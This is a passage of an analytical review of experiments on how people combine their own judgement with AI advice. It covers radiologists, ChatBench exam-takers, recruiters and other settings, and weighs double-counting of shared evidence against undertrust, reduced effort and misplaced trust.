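4. The researchers then checked which kind of evidence better explained the probabilities that radiologists gave with the AI, and estimated b and d. Because a single reading is noisy, they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for random error.

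The version in which readers ignore the overlap fit the answers much better. Its misfit, by the researchers' measure, was 3.3, compared with 32.2 for a version in which readers allow for the overlap on the finding in question and 29.3 for one in which they also use the information about the patient's other findings. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own. Since d is near 1, they did not exaggerate their own evidence, unlike the fact-checkers in a later experiment. Co-author Alex Moehring explains this difference in an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*.

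The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for undertrust. Many radiologists' unaided probabilities were too high, averaging 23% for findings that were present about 15% of the time. When the researchers first corrected for such errors, ignoring the overlap still explained the answers best, but b became 0.60 and d became 0.64. By that estimate, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost as much weight as their own. All three versions also fit less well after the correction. The comparison cannot rule out a partial allowance for the overlap, like the one participants in Bonn typically made, because it includes only readers who ignore the overlap completely and readers who allow for it completely.

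### What each error does alone and together

The cue model from the previous section shows how the errors interact. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, and the radiologist and the AI are equally capable, with an overlap of 0.9. The radiologist alone puts the probability that it is present at 80%, and the AI predicts 60%.

| Reader | Probability after seeing the AI's 60% |
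|---|---|
| Bayes-rational | 72% |
| Undertrust only (b = 0.26) | 78% |
| Correlation neglect only | 86% |
| Both errors | 82% |

The Bayes-rational reader drops below 80%, even though the AI's 60% on its own favours the finding. Because the AI has mostly the same evidence, its prediction should have been close to the radiologist's, so the lower number suggests that the radiologist read too much into the image. A reader who neglects the overlap treats the 60% as a little extra support and becomes more confident. A reader who only undertrusts the AI becomes less confident, but not by enough. A reader who makes both errors still becomes more confident, but by less than from neglect alone, because undertrust partly offsets neglect.

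When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average than they had without it, while a Bayes-rational reader would have given lower ones. The findings were present in only about 15% of cases, so a radiologist who forgets that the prediction comes from the same image would see a prediction of 30% as evidence for a finding.

### Does double-counting explain the loss?

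Undertrust alone cannot explain why AI advice makes decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people whose only error is underreacting to advice do at least as well with it as without it, for every prediction the AI might give and not just on average. But correlation neglect can make decisions worse at any level of trust above zero.

As a test, the researchers divided the readings into three groups. In the first, a reader who neglects the overlap would move their assessment in the right direction without going too far, so the AI should help. In the second, they would move it in the right direction but possibly too far. In the third, they would move it in the wrong direction, so the AI should do harm. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed the average gap between the readers' assessments and the correct answer, so negative numbers are improvements. The last row is the average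 across the groups, weighted by size.

| Expected effect of the AI under neglect | Share of readings | Observed | Bayes-rational | Undertrust only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Does harm | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 |

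Only the model with both errors has the right sign in every group, and it reproduces the overall lack of gain. A Bayes-rational reader would have reduced the gap by 0.077, about a third, and a reader with undertrust alone would have achieved most of that reduction. The last two columns differ in trust as well as neglect, because the researchers estimated trust separately for each, at 0.53 without neglect and 0.26 with it.

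Part of the 0.077 comes from correcting the radiologists' tendency to give probabilities that are too high, which the Bayes-rational reader in this comparison does in addition to using the AI's advice. In a separate check, correcting the radiologists' own probabilities reduced the average gap without the AI from 0.226 to 0.187, so as much as half of the potential gain might be available without AI.

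The model is much less successful at predicting the size of the effects. In the two groups where the radiologists did worse with the AI, the model predicts only about a fifth of the total harm. Correlation neglect can explain why uncertain predictions did harm, but something else must account for most of the measured harm.

Part of the rest may come from chance variation between the first and second readings, since the groups depend on what the radiologist said without the AI. The radiologists may also have taken the AI's numbers too literally. In the first group of 159 radiologists, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of cases in which the two main findings were present. Moving towards an inflated prediction makes a reader less accurate even if the reader and the AI share no evidence. None of the three models tests this explanation separately.

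A third possibility is that seeing a prediction makes radiologists discount their own reading. With d = 0.88, a radiologist who would otherwise say 5% would say 7% after seeing an uninformative prediction. But the effect was not consistent, since d was 1.07 when the researchers included every condition the AI made predictions for. In that larger set, b was again 0.26, and the assumption that radiologists ignore the overlap again explained their answers best.

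### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

A hospital can look at the AI's prediction before deciding who should read an X-ray. For each level of the prediction, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI, and chose the option with the lowest combined cost of mistakes and radiologists' time. They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient with or without the AI, and the AI's prediction is free. They also assumed a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding, which is about the median value implied by the radiologists' recommendations. The dollar cost of a missed finding is unknown, so they tried a wide range of values.

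For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share that should go to a radiologist rises to 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The AI still decides the cases in which it is confident. Its predictions help radiologists when it is confident that a finding is absent, but even then the AI alone does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the division of cases that minimises mistakes also saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

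If the radiologists were Bayes-rational and a missed finding cost $10,000, 79% of cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. The AI should decide the rest alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases.

This calculation is better evidence of impairment than the average gap because it counts wrong decisions and weights them by how serious they are. It suggests that for a large group of patients, whom a hospital could identify in advance, these radiologists made better decisions without the AI's prediction.

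The savings are less certain. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but the $10 pays for a reading of the whole X-ray. If a radiologist still has to check the same image for other conditions, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little. The results were similar when the researchers used the actual time spent per case instead of a fixed fee. They also assumed that radiologists would read the same way after the change, but a radiologist who receives only the cases that were difficult for the AI would soon realise this and might read them differently.

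In a 2025 editorial, co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argue for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Moehring's suggestions to Krass would keep the two working together. He suggests training people to combine probabilities better and training AI systems on information that the human is not already using. The second would reduce the overlap in evidence, so that treating the AI as an independent source would be close to correct, but such a system might be less accurate alone.

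### Differences between radiologists

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate on the two main findings with the AI. An earlier analysis of 140 of them found that a radiologist's accuracy alone did not consistently predict how much the AI would help. Martin analyzed all 227, considering accuracy together with calibration, measured by how close a radiologist's average confidence was to their accuracy. He assessed each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on patients other than the one for whom he measured the improvement, to avoid mistaking chance errors for low ability.

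Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and so did better-calibrated ones. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. These differences are as large as the average gain of 0.5 points, but the calibration result is not very robust. It was clear among the 35 radiologists who always read the X-ray without the AI first, but much weaker among the 33 who read the same patients in varying order.

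Calibration also does not measure double-counting. A radiologist can know exactly how reliable their own readings are and still treat an AI's reading of the same image as independent evidence. Martin's results may help predict who benefits from AI, but they do not show who double-counts.

Radiologists in other settings may give an AI much more weight. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested no cancer was present. They also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI missed. Both findings concern only cases in which the AI was wrong, so they do not show whether readers trusted it too much overall.

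## Workers answering exam questions with GPT-4o or Llama

The radiologists all used the same AI, so Kong and colleagues could not use their answers to test whether people give an AI less weight when it shares more of their evidence. They look for this effect in ChatBench, a dataset of people answering exam questions with one of two chatbots, and use it to estimate trust, overlap and awareness. But both chatbots were more accurate than their users and seem to have had little evidence in common with them, so double-counting was very unlikely to do harm.

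### The ChatBench experiment

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

Each participant used either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model. They answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, which they could ask anything, though they could not paste in the question. A random half also had to answer each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, so they answered those questions twice. Before answering a question, participants said whether they were not, somewhat or very confident that they knew how to approach it.

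The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people with AI come from the half who answered alone first. For the AI alone, Chang and colleagues gave the model the full question about 50 times and averaged the results.

| Subject | AI | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41% | 73% | 85% |
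| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| High school mathematics | Llama | 45% | 64% | 64% |
| College mathematics | Llama | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Conceptual physics | Llama | 46% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79% | 74% | 49% |

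People did better with the chatbot than alone in every row except the last. Chang and colleagues found that after chatting, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

### Accuracy before and after the advice

Kong and colleagues analyze 2,199 pairs of before-and-after answers from 315 workers to 389 questions. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The gain was about 25 percentage points with GPT-4o and 17 with Llama.

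These pairs exclude 685 others in which the chatbot never gave a clear answer, and the gain would be smaller if they were included. At the rates Chang and colleagues report, a person who gets 60 out of 100 questions right alone would still get 54 of those right with the chatbot and would correct about 22 of the other 40, a net gain of 16.

| | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 1,160 | 1,039 |
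| Accuracy of workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker right after a wrong recommendation | 51 | 74 |
| Worker wrong after a right recommendation | 89 | 66 |

GPT-4o outperformed the workers who used it by more than chance would plausibly explain, so it falls in the automation region. The difference between Llama and the workers who used it could easily be due to chance, so Kong and colleagues place Llama on the boundary between complementarity and automation.

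In this comparison, "the AI alone" means the score a worker would have had by accepting every recommendation the chatbot made in these conversations. Llama scored 78.7% by this measure, but averaged only about 64% across all 396 questions when it received them directly. Part of the difference comes from leaving out conversations without an answer, and part may come from how the workers prompted it. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations after which participants correctly answered questions that Llama almost always got wrong on its own. In 43% of them, Llama had given the correct answer. If the workers' prompts helped Llama reach 78.7%, the workers may have contributed more than the comparison suggests.

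Workers responded to the two chatbots in much the same way. They answered incorrectly after 9% of GPT-4o's correct recommendations and 8% of Llama's, and answered correctly after 38% of GPT-4o's wrong recommendations and 33% of Llama's. Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in gains to how often each AI and its users were right to begin with, although the margin of error is wide.

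### How two AIs can separate trust from awareness

A researcher needs two AIs that differ in overlap to tell whether people distrust an AI or are allowing for overlap. Only people who allow for overlap should give the two AIs different weights.

Suppose a worker with a trust of 0.5 uses two AIs, each as capable as the worker, with overlaps of 0.2 and 0.8. If the worker neglects the overlap, they give each AI a weight of 0.5. If they allow for it fully, the weights are 0.42 and 0.28. Trust scales both weights equally, so it does not affect their ratio. A researcher can therefore work out the worker's awareness of the overlap from the ratio, and then trust from the size of the weights.

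Each ChatBench participant used only one AI, although Kong and colleagues describe the setup as pairing the same workers with different AIs. The method therefore depends on random assignment having made the two groups similar.

Kong and colleagues also need a number for the worker's evidence and one for the AI's. For the worker, they use the share of correct answers at the stated level of confidence, which was 28.7% for "not confident", 56.9% for "somewhat confident" and 78.7% for "very confident". For the AI, they use its accuracy over its about 50 direct attempts at the same question. They convert both numbers to log-odds and estimate how strongly each predicts whether the worker's final answer is right.

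They do this in two ways. One is to infer trust, awareness and both overlaps together from the weights. The other is to estimate overlap directly, from how closely workers' unaided success on a question follows the AI's, and then work out trust and awareness.

| | Inferred from the weights | Overlap estimated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| Awareness | 0.315 | 1 |
| Overlap with GPT-4o | 0.478 | 0.071 |
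| Overlap with Llama | 0.365 | 0.127 |

The two methods give consistent results only for trust. Workers allowed for about a third of the overlap according to one method and all of it according to the other. The methods also give different results for which AI had more in common with the workers. Kong and colleagues prefer the direct estimates of overlap, and conclude that awareness is above zero but that the data don't show how far above.

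### Did workers trust the AI too little?

A trust of 0.285 is close to the 0.26 estimated for the radiologists. Kong and colleagues cap the AI's accuracy at 99.5%, so if it was right on all 50 attempts at a question, they count its evidence as 199 to 1. A worker with a trust of 0.285 treats this as about 4.5 to 1. Different caps give estimates of trust between 0.22 and 0.37.

However, workers never saw those 50 attempts. They saw one conversation, in which they might have left out a number or asked a slightly different question. Chang and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o was right on every direct attempt but the participant's final answer was wrong. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. A worker who accepted every recommendation would still have got some of these questions wrong, and the method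 would wrongly count those errors as undertrust. The true level of trust is therefore probably higher than 0.285.

Better evidence of undertrust comes from cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the worker's first answer. Workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of these cases. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

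With Llama, the same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule didn't use, and sometimes spot a mistake. The evidence that workers trusted the AI too little is therefore fairly good for GPT-4o but weak for Llama.

### How much evidence did they share?

The direct estimates of overlap average about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero for moral scenarios. Kong and colleagues suggest that people and AIs use the same procedures in mathematics but reason differently about moral questions.

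The method, though, measures whether people and the AI find the same questions easy. Two solvers can struggle with the same long calculation without sharing any evidence about its answer. The estimate also uses the average success of many workers on a question, which is weak evidence of what any one of them knew. It depends on the cap too, because it divides by the variance of the AI's log-odds, and about 62% of the observations are at one of the two limits. The figures are better evidence that overlap varies between subjects than of how large it is.

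The other method's higher estimates of the overlap, 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama, exceed the maximum possible. Kong and colleagues put the workers' capability at about 0.39, GPT-4o's at 2.02 and Llama's at 1.64. Since the shared evidence cannot exceed the worker's own, the overlap can be at most 0.39/2.02, or 0.19, for GPT-4o and 0.39/1.64, or 0.24, for Llama. The estimates are about two and a half times the limit for GPT-4o and one and a half times the limit for Llama.

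### Did workers allow for the overlap?

Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect for three reasons. One is that the direct estimate of overlap stays above zero however they resample the data. This shows that there was some shared evidence to double-count, but not that workers noticed it.

They also find that the model inferred from the weights fits 141 times worse when they fix awareness at zero. In the model, a person who neglects the overlap gives their own evidence a weight of 1. The fitted values imply weights of roughly 0.25 for workers using GPT-4o and 0.55 for those using Llama, and nearly all of the extra misfit comes from the gap between these weights and 1. But a worker may discount their first thoughts without considering overlap, for instance because the chatbot has just shown them a worked solution. The measure of those first thoughts is also crude, since it has only three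 levels and workers answered it before trying the question.

The third reason is that the AI's accuracy on a question helps predict the worker's final answer, even after accounting for whether the worker's first answer and the AI's recommendation were right. This result is barely significant. It could mean that workers recognize a convincing explanation, which again they could do without allowing for shared evidence.

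The weight workers give the AI was meant to show whether they allow for the overlap in evidence, but GPT-4o and Llama are too similar for this test to work in ChatBench. Given the direct estimates of overlap and the capabilities above, a worker who allowed for the overlap completely would give GPT-4o's evidence only 2% more weight than Llama's, while one who neglected it would weight both equally. The margin of error on trust alone is more than ten percent in each direction, which is too wide to detect that difference.

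### Why impairment could not appear

At even odds, impairment requires both a high overlap and an AI weaker than the person. At a trust of 0.285, the overlap must be above about 0.86. If the true level of trust is higher, this threshold is lower, but it is still 0.5 at full trust. The highest direct estimate of the overlap is 0.25, for Llama in mathematics, and even the implausible value of 0.478 is below 0.5.

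The AIs were also too strong to test impairment, the model's most distinctive prediction, since both had more than four times the workers' estimated capability. The large gain in accuracy is consistent with the model but does little to support it, because any theory in which people pay some attention to better advice would also predict a gain.

Moral scenarios with Llama come closest to a test, because the AI was much less accurate than the participants on these questions. Participants scored 79% alone. With Llama, those who answered alone first scored 74%, and those who went straight to the chatbot scored 72%. Neither drop is statistically significant. Participants assigned to GPT-4o scored 73% alone on the same questions, so differences of this size can arise between groups without any advice. Even if the drops are real, double-counting is unlikely to have caused them, because the estimated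 overlap for moral scenarios is zero.

If workers neglect the overlap completely, the model's formulas predict that GPT-4o alone will do 3.8 points better than workers who use it, and Llama alone 4.2 points better. GPT-4o's actual lead was 3.3 points, but workers with Llama did 0.8 points better than Llama alone. Kong and colleagues do not use these formulas for their results, because the model assumes two equally likely answers and the exam questions have four options. The error for Llama may also reflect what workers gained from reading its explanations, which the model reduces to a single probability.

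Under the same assumptions, workers lose at most 0.3 points from neglect and about 4.5 from undertrust when the loss is split Kong and colleagues' way. These amounts depend heavily on which error is corrected first. Workers who learned to allow for the overlap while their trust stayed at 0.285 would gain two to three points.

### Average effects across experiments

ChatBench fits a pattern found in many other studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

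Kong and colleagues cite this analysis as finding that human-AI teams perform worse on average, but that is true only when the teams are compared with whichever does better alone, the human or the AI.

The results depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better to begin with. When the AI was better, people with AI did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. When the human was better, the pair did 0.46 better than the human alone, a clear gain on average. This suggests that advice from a weaker AI does not usually impair decisions, even though this is where one would expect double-counting to do so. It does not rule out impairment in tasks with high overlap, because the analysis did not measure overlap and its average combines very different experiments.

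Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Average difference, in standard deviations | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
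| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison in the 2026 analysis rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The shortfall has also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

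The newer analysis is less reassuring about weak AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the human, but not when the human was stronger. They warn that comparisons between groups of studies are exploratory because the studies also differ in tasks, participants and how people worked with the AI.

### What stronger models would change

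GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. For people like the ChatBench workers, the theory implies that double-counting matters less as the AI improves. Suppose an AI has a capability of 10, which makes it right 98.7% of the time on yes-or-no questions at even odds. A worker with a capability of 0.39 is right 67% of the time. Even if the AI has all of the worker's evidence, that evidence is only 3.9% of the AI's total, so counting it twice makes little difference.

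If this worker neglects the overlap and has a trust of 0.285, they are right 97.3% of the time with the AI. Full trust would raise this to 98.6%, almost the same as the AI alone. In either case, the advice makes the worker much more accurate. Nearly all of their remaining loss comes from trusting the AI too little, and they would do slightly better by accepting every AI answer.

Using newer models would therefore not make ChatBench a better test of impairment. A useful test would pair an AI with people who know at least as much as it does, on a task where they already have most of the evidence it uses.

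## Harm from AI advice that has other causes

AI advice can make people less accurate even when they share no evidence with the AI. They may put less effort into their own judgement, rely on the AI in cases it used to get right, or overestimate its accuracy. Experimenters have studied all three causes, but they mostly found that people did worse than with a weaker AI, or did worse only in cases where the AI was wrong. Only one experiment, on lie detection, found that people did worse on average than they had alone, and the advice they received was less accurate than guessing.

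### Less effort with a better AI

In an experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview, considering only their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so every case had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

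One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each one. The table covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are adjusted for differences between the groups.

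| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10, including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis) on the ten-point score, which rewards confidence in correct decisions and penalizes it in wrong ones. This is weak evidence that a better AI can be worse for its users than a weaker one. Neither group did worse than the recruiters with no AI, so the result is not evidence that AI advice impaired their decisions.

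Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, criticises the account of this experiment in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, but Mollick writes that they made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Collins thinks the more important gap is between the 74% these recruiters scored and the 85% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Collins would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

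Collins also doubts that the weaker AI's advantage would replicate. Participants read in the instructions that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any effect might come from this wording rather than the AI's accuracy.

The difference in time is much more convincing, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer but didn't open noticeably more sections. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters think for longer, but the better one did not clearly make them work less than they would have alone.

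Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters followed the weaker AI in 53% of cases and the better one in 74%. Combined with the recruiters' accuracy, the 53% figure implies that they rejected more than 90% of the weaker AI's wrong recommendations, which is implausible for people who are right 72% of the time when working alone. The measure may record something other than agreement with the AI's yes or no.

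In Dell'Acqua's model of effort, a recruiter can rely on the AI or make the effort to find out the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.7 and checking is worth 0.8, so the recruiter checks and is always right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking. With no AI and even odds, guessing would be worth only 0.5, so the recruiter would check. The 85% AI therefore lowers the recruiter's accuracy from 100% to 85%.

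This recruiter is Bayes-rational and shares no evidence with the AI. Free information cannot make them worse off by their own standard, and their payoff, after subtracting the effort of checking, has risen from 0.8 to 0.85. But an employer who cares only about correct decisions is worse off.

Double-counting could not easily produce the pattern in Dell'Acqua's experiment. Suppose, in Kong and colleagues' model, that yes and no are equally likely and that a recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time without AI takes the AI's evidence at face value. With the 85%-accurate AI, this recruiter would be right at least 83.6% of the time, even if the AI's evidence included all of theirs. With the 75%-accurate AI, they would be right at most 81.5% of the time, even if the two shared no evidence. A recruiter whose only error was double-counting would therefore have done better with the more accurate AI.

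### An update that changes the AI's mistakes

People can learn from using an AI when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the wrong cases.

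To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they labelled 150 objects as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could also choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

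After 75 objects, some players received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version made no new mistakes. For instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than before. In another group, the new version made mistakes on objects the old one had got right. These players did worse than players who still had the old 80% version, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance later stabilised.

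An outdated habit can cost a player most of their earnings in the game. A player who knows which 20% of objects the old AI gets wrong can accept its advice on the rest and earn $3.20 per 100 objects. Suppose the new AI is wrong about 15% of objects, all of them among those where the player has learned to trust the AI's advice. With the same habit, the player now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents. After learning the new pattern, they could earn $3.40.

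Like the recruiter experiment, this one compares a better AI with a weaker one. Kong and colleagues cite the conference version, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), among the evidence that a more capable AI can hurt performance. The experiment does show this harm, but double-counting cannot be the reason, because the game assigned the correct labels at random, so players had no evidence of their own about whether an object was defective.

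Retraining an AI often introduces new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data made better predictions overall, but were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases the earlier models had got right. Penalising new mistakes during training raised this share and, up to a point, did so with little loss in performance.

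### Trusting a weak adviser

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people don't know how good an AI is. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Two were lying, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

Each participant judged five transcripts alone, then saw an AI's answers one at a time and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The experimenters selected transcripts to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

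| Adviser's accuracy | Participants who did not know it | Participants who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Did significantly worse than alone | Avoided the loss |
| 40% | Did slightly worse, possibly by chance | Did no better than alone |
| 60% | Did significantly better than alone | Did significantly better than alone |

The 20% adviser impaired decisions in the strict sense, because the same people did better before they saw its advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. They attribute the excessive reliance on weak advisers to the gap between these expectations and the advisers' real accuracy. As in Kong and colleagues' formula for overtrust, too much trust in a weak AI can do harm without any overlap in evidence.

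Shared evidence may still have contributed to the harm. Participants working alone did worse than chance on the transcripts used for the 20%-accurate adviser, so the same false clues may have misled both them and GPT-4. However, knowing the adviser's accuracy prevented the loss, even though participants still didn't know how much its evidence overlapped with theirs. This suggests that misplaced trust was the main cause, but lower trust would also have reduced any harm from double-counting.

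### Adopting answers without weighing them

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments at the Wharton School and online, with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

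Participants with AI could consult a GPT-4o chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer about half of the questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those without it got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

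The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% counts only the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, so it is not impairment. The table also includes the questions on which the chatbot was right. In the second and third experiments, everyone had the chatbot for six questions and worked alone on one, which gives the figures in the first column.

| Condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot available |
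|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Participants did better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without it, except in the last row, where the two figures are about the same. People in that group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they were right. They did so well alone that such an unreliable chatbot could barely improve their results.

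The experiments also don't show that participants stopped thinking. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right almost always has good reason to follow it, and these participants had no warning that it would be wrong so often. The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 20% to 42%. Participants may have thought harder because of the bonus, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment combined the bonus and feedback, so it cannot separate these explanations. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not always irrational and can be the best choice when the AI is more accurate.

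### Ignoring how common something is

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, in which people judge a case only by the AI's recommendation and ignore how common the outcome is in general.

In the rare-disease example, where the AI flags 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. A doctor who implicitly treats sick and healthy patients as equally common would put the chance at 98.6%. A doctor who mistakes the chance that a sick patient is flagged for the chance that a flagged patient is sick would put it at 70%.

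Double-counting can also make a doctor give the base rate too little weight, but it differs from base-rate neglect in how its effects change with the prior odds and the overlap in evidence. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, ignoring the base rate does no harm however much evidence the doctor and the AI share, but double-counting a weaker AI's evidence still can. If one answer is much more likely and they share no evidence, only base-rate neglect, of the two errors, does harm. Base-rate neglect can also affect a doctor whose only evidence is the AI's recommendation.

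Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface to correct the error. The user first states a probability, then sees the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and finally sees the combined probability from Bayes' rule. This could double-count evidence that both the user and the AI have used. If the doctor has also flagged the patient and enters 6.5%, the formula gives 83.1% after the AI's flag, even when both flags rest on the same test.

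### Telling the causes apart

The causes predict different things about when harm should occur and what should remove it.

| Cause | Can do harm without overlap | What should remove the harm | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-counting | No | An AI that uses different evidence | Excess confidence when the person and the AI agree |
| Reduced effort | Yes | A reason to keep working on one's own judgement | Less time, and worse judgements before seeing the advice |
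| Broken expectations | Yes | Practice with the new AI | No harm to people who never used the old one |
| Misplaced trust | Yes | Accurate information about the AI's quality | Expectations above the AI's real accuracy |
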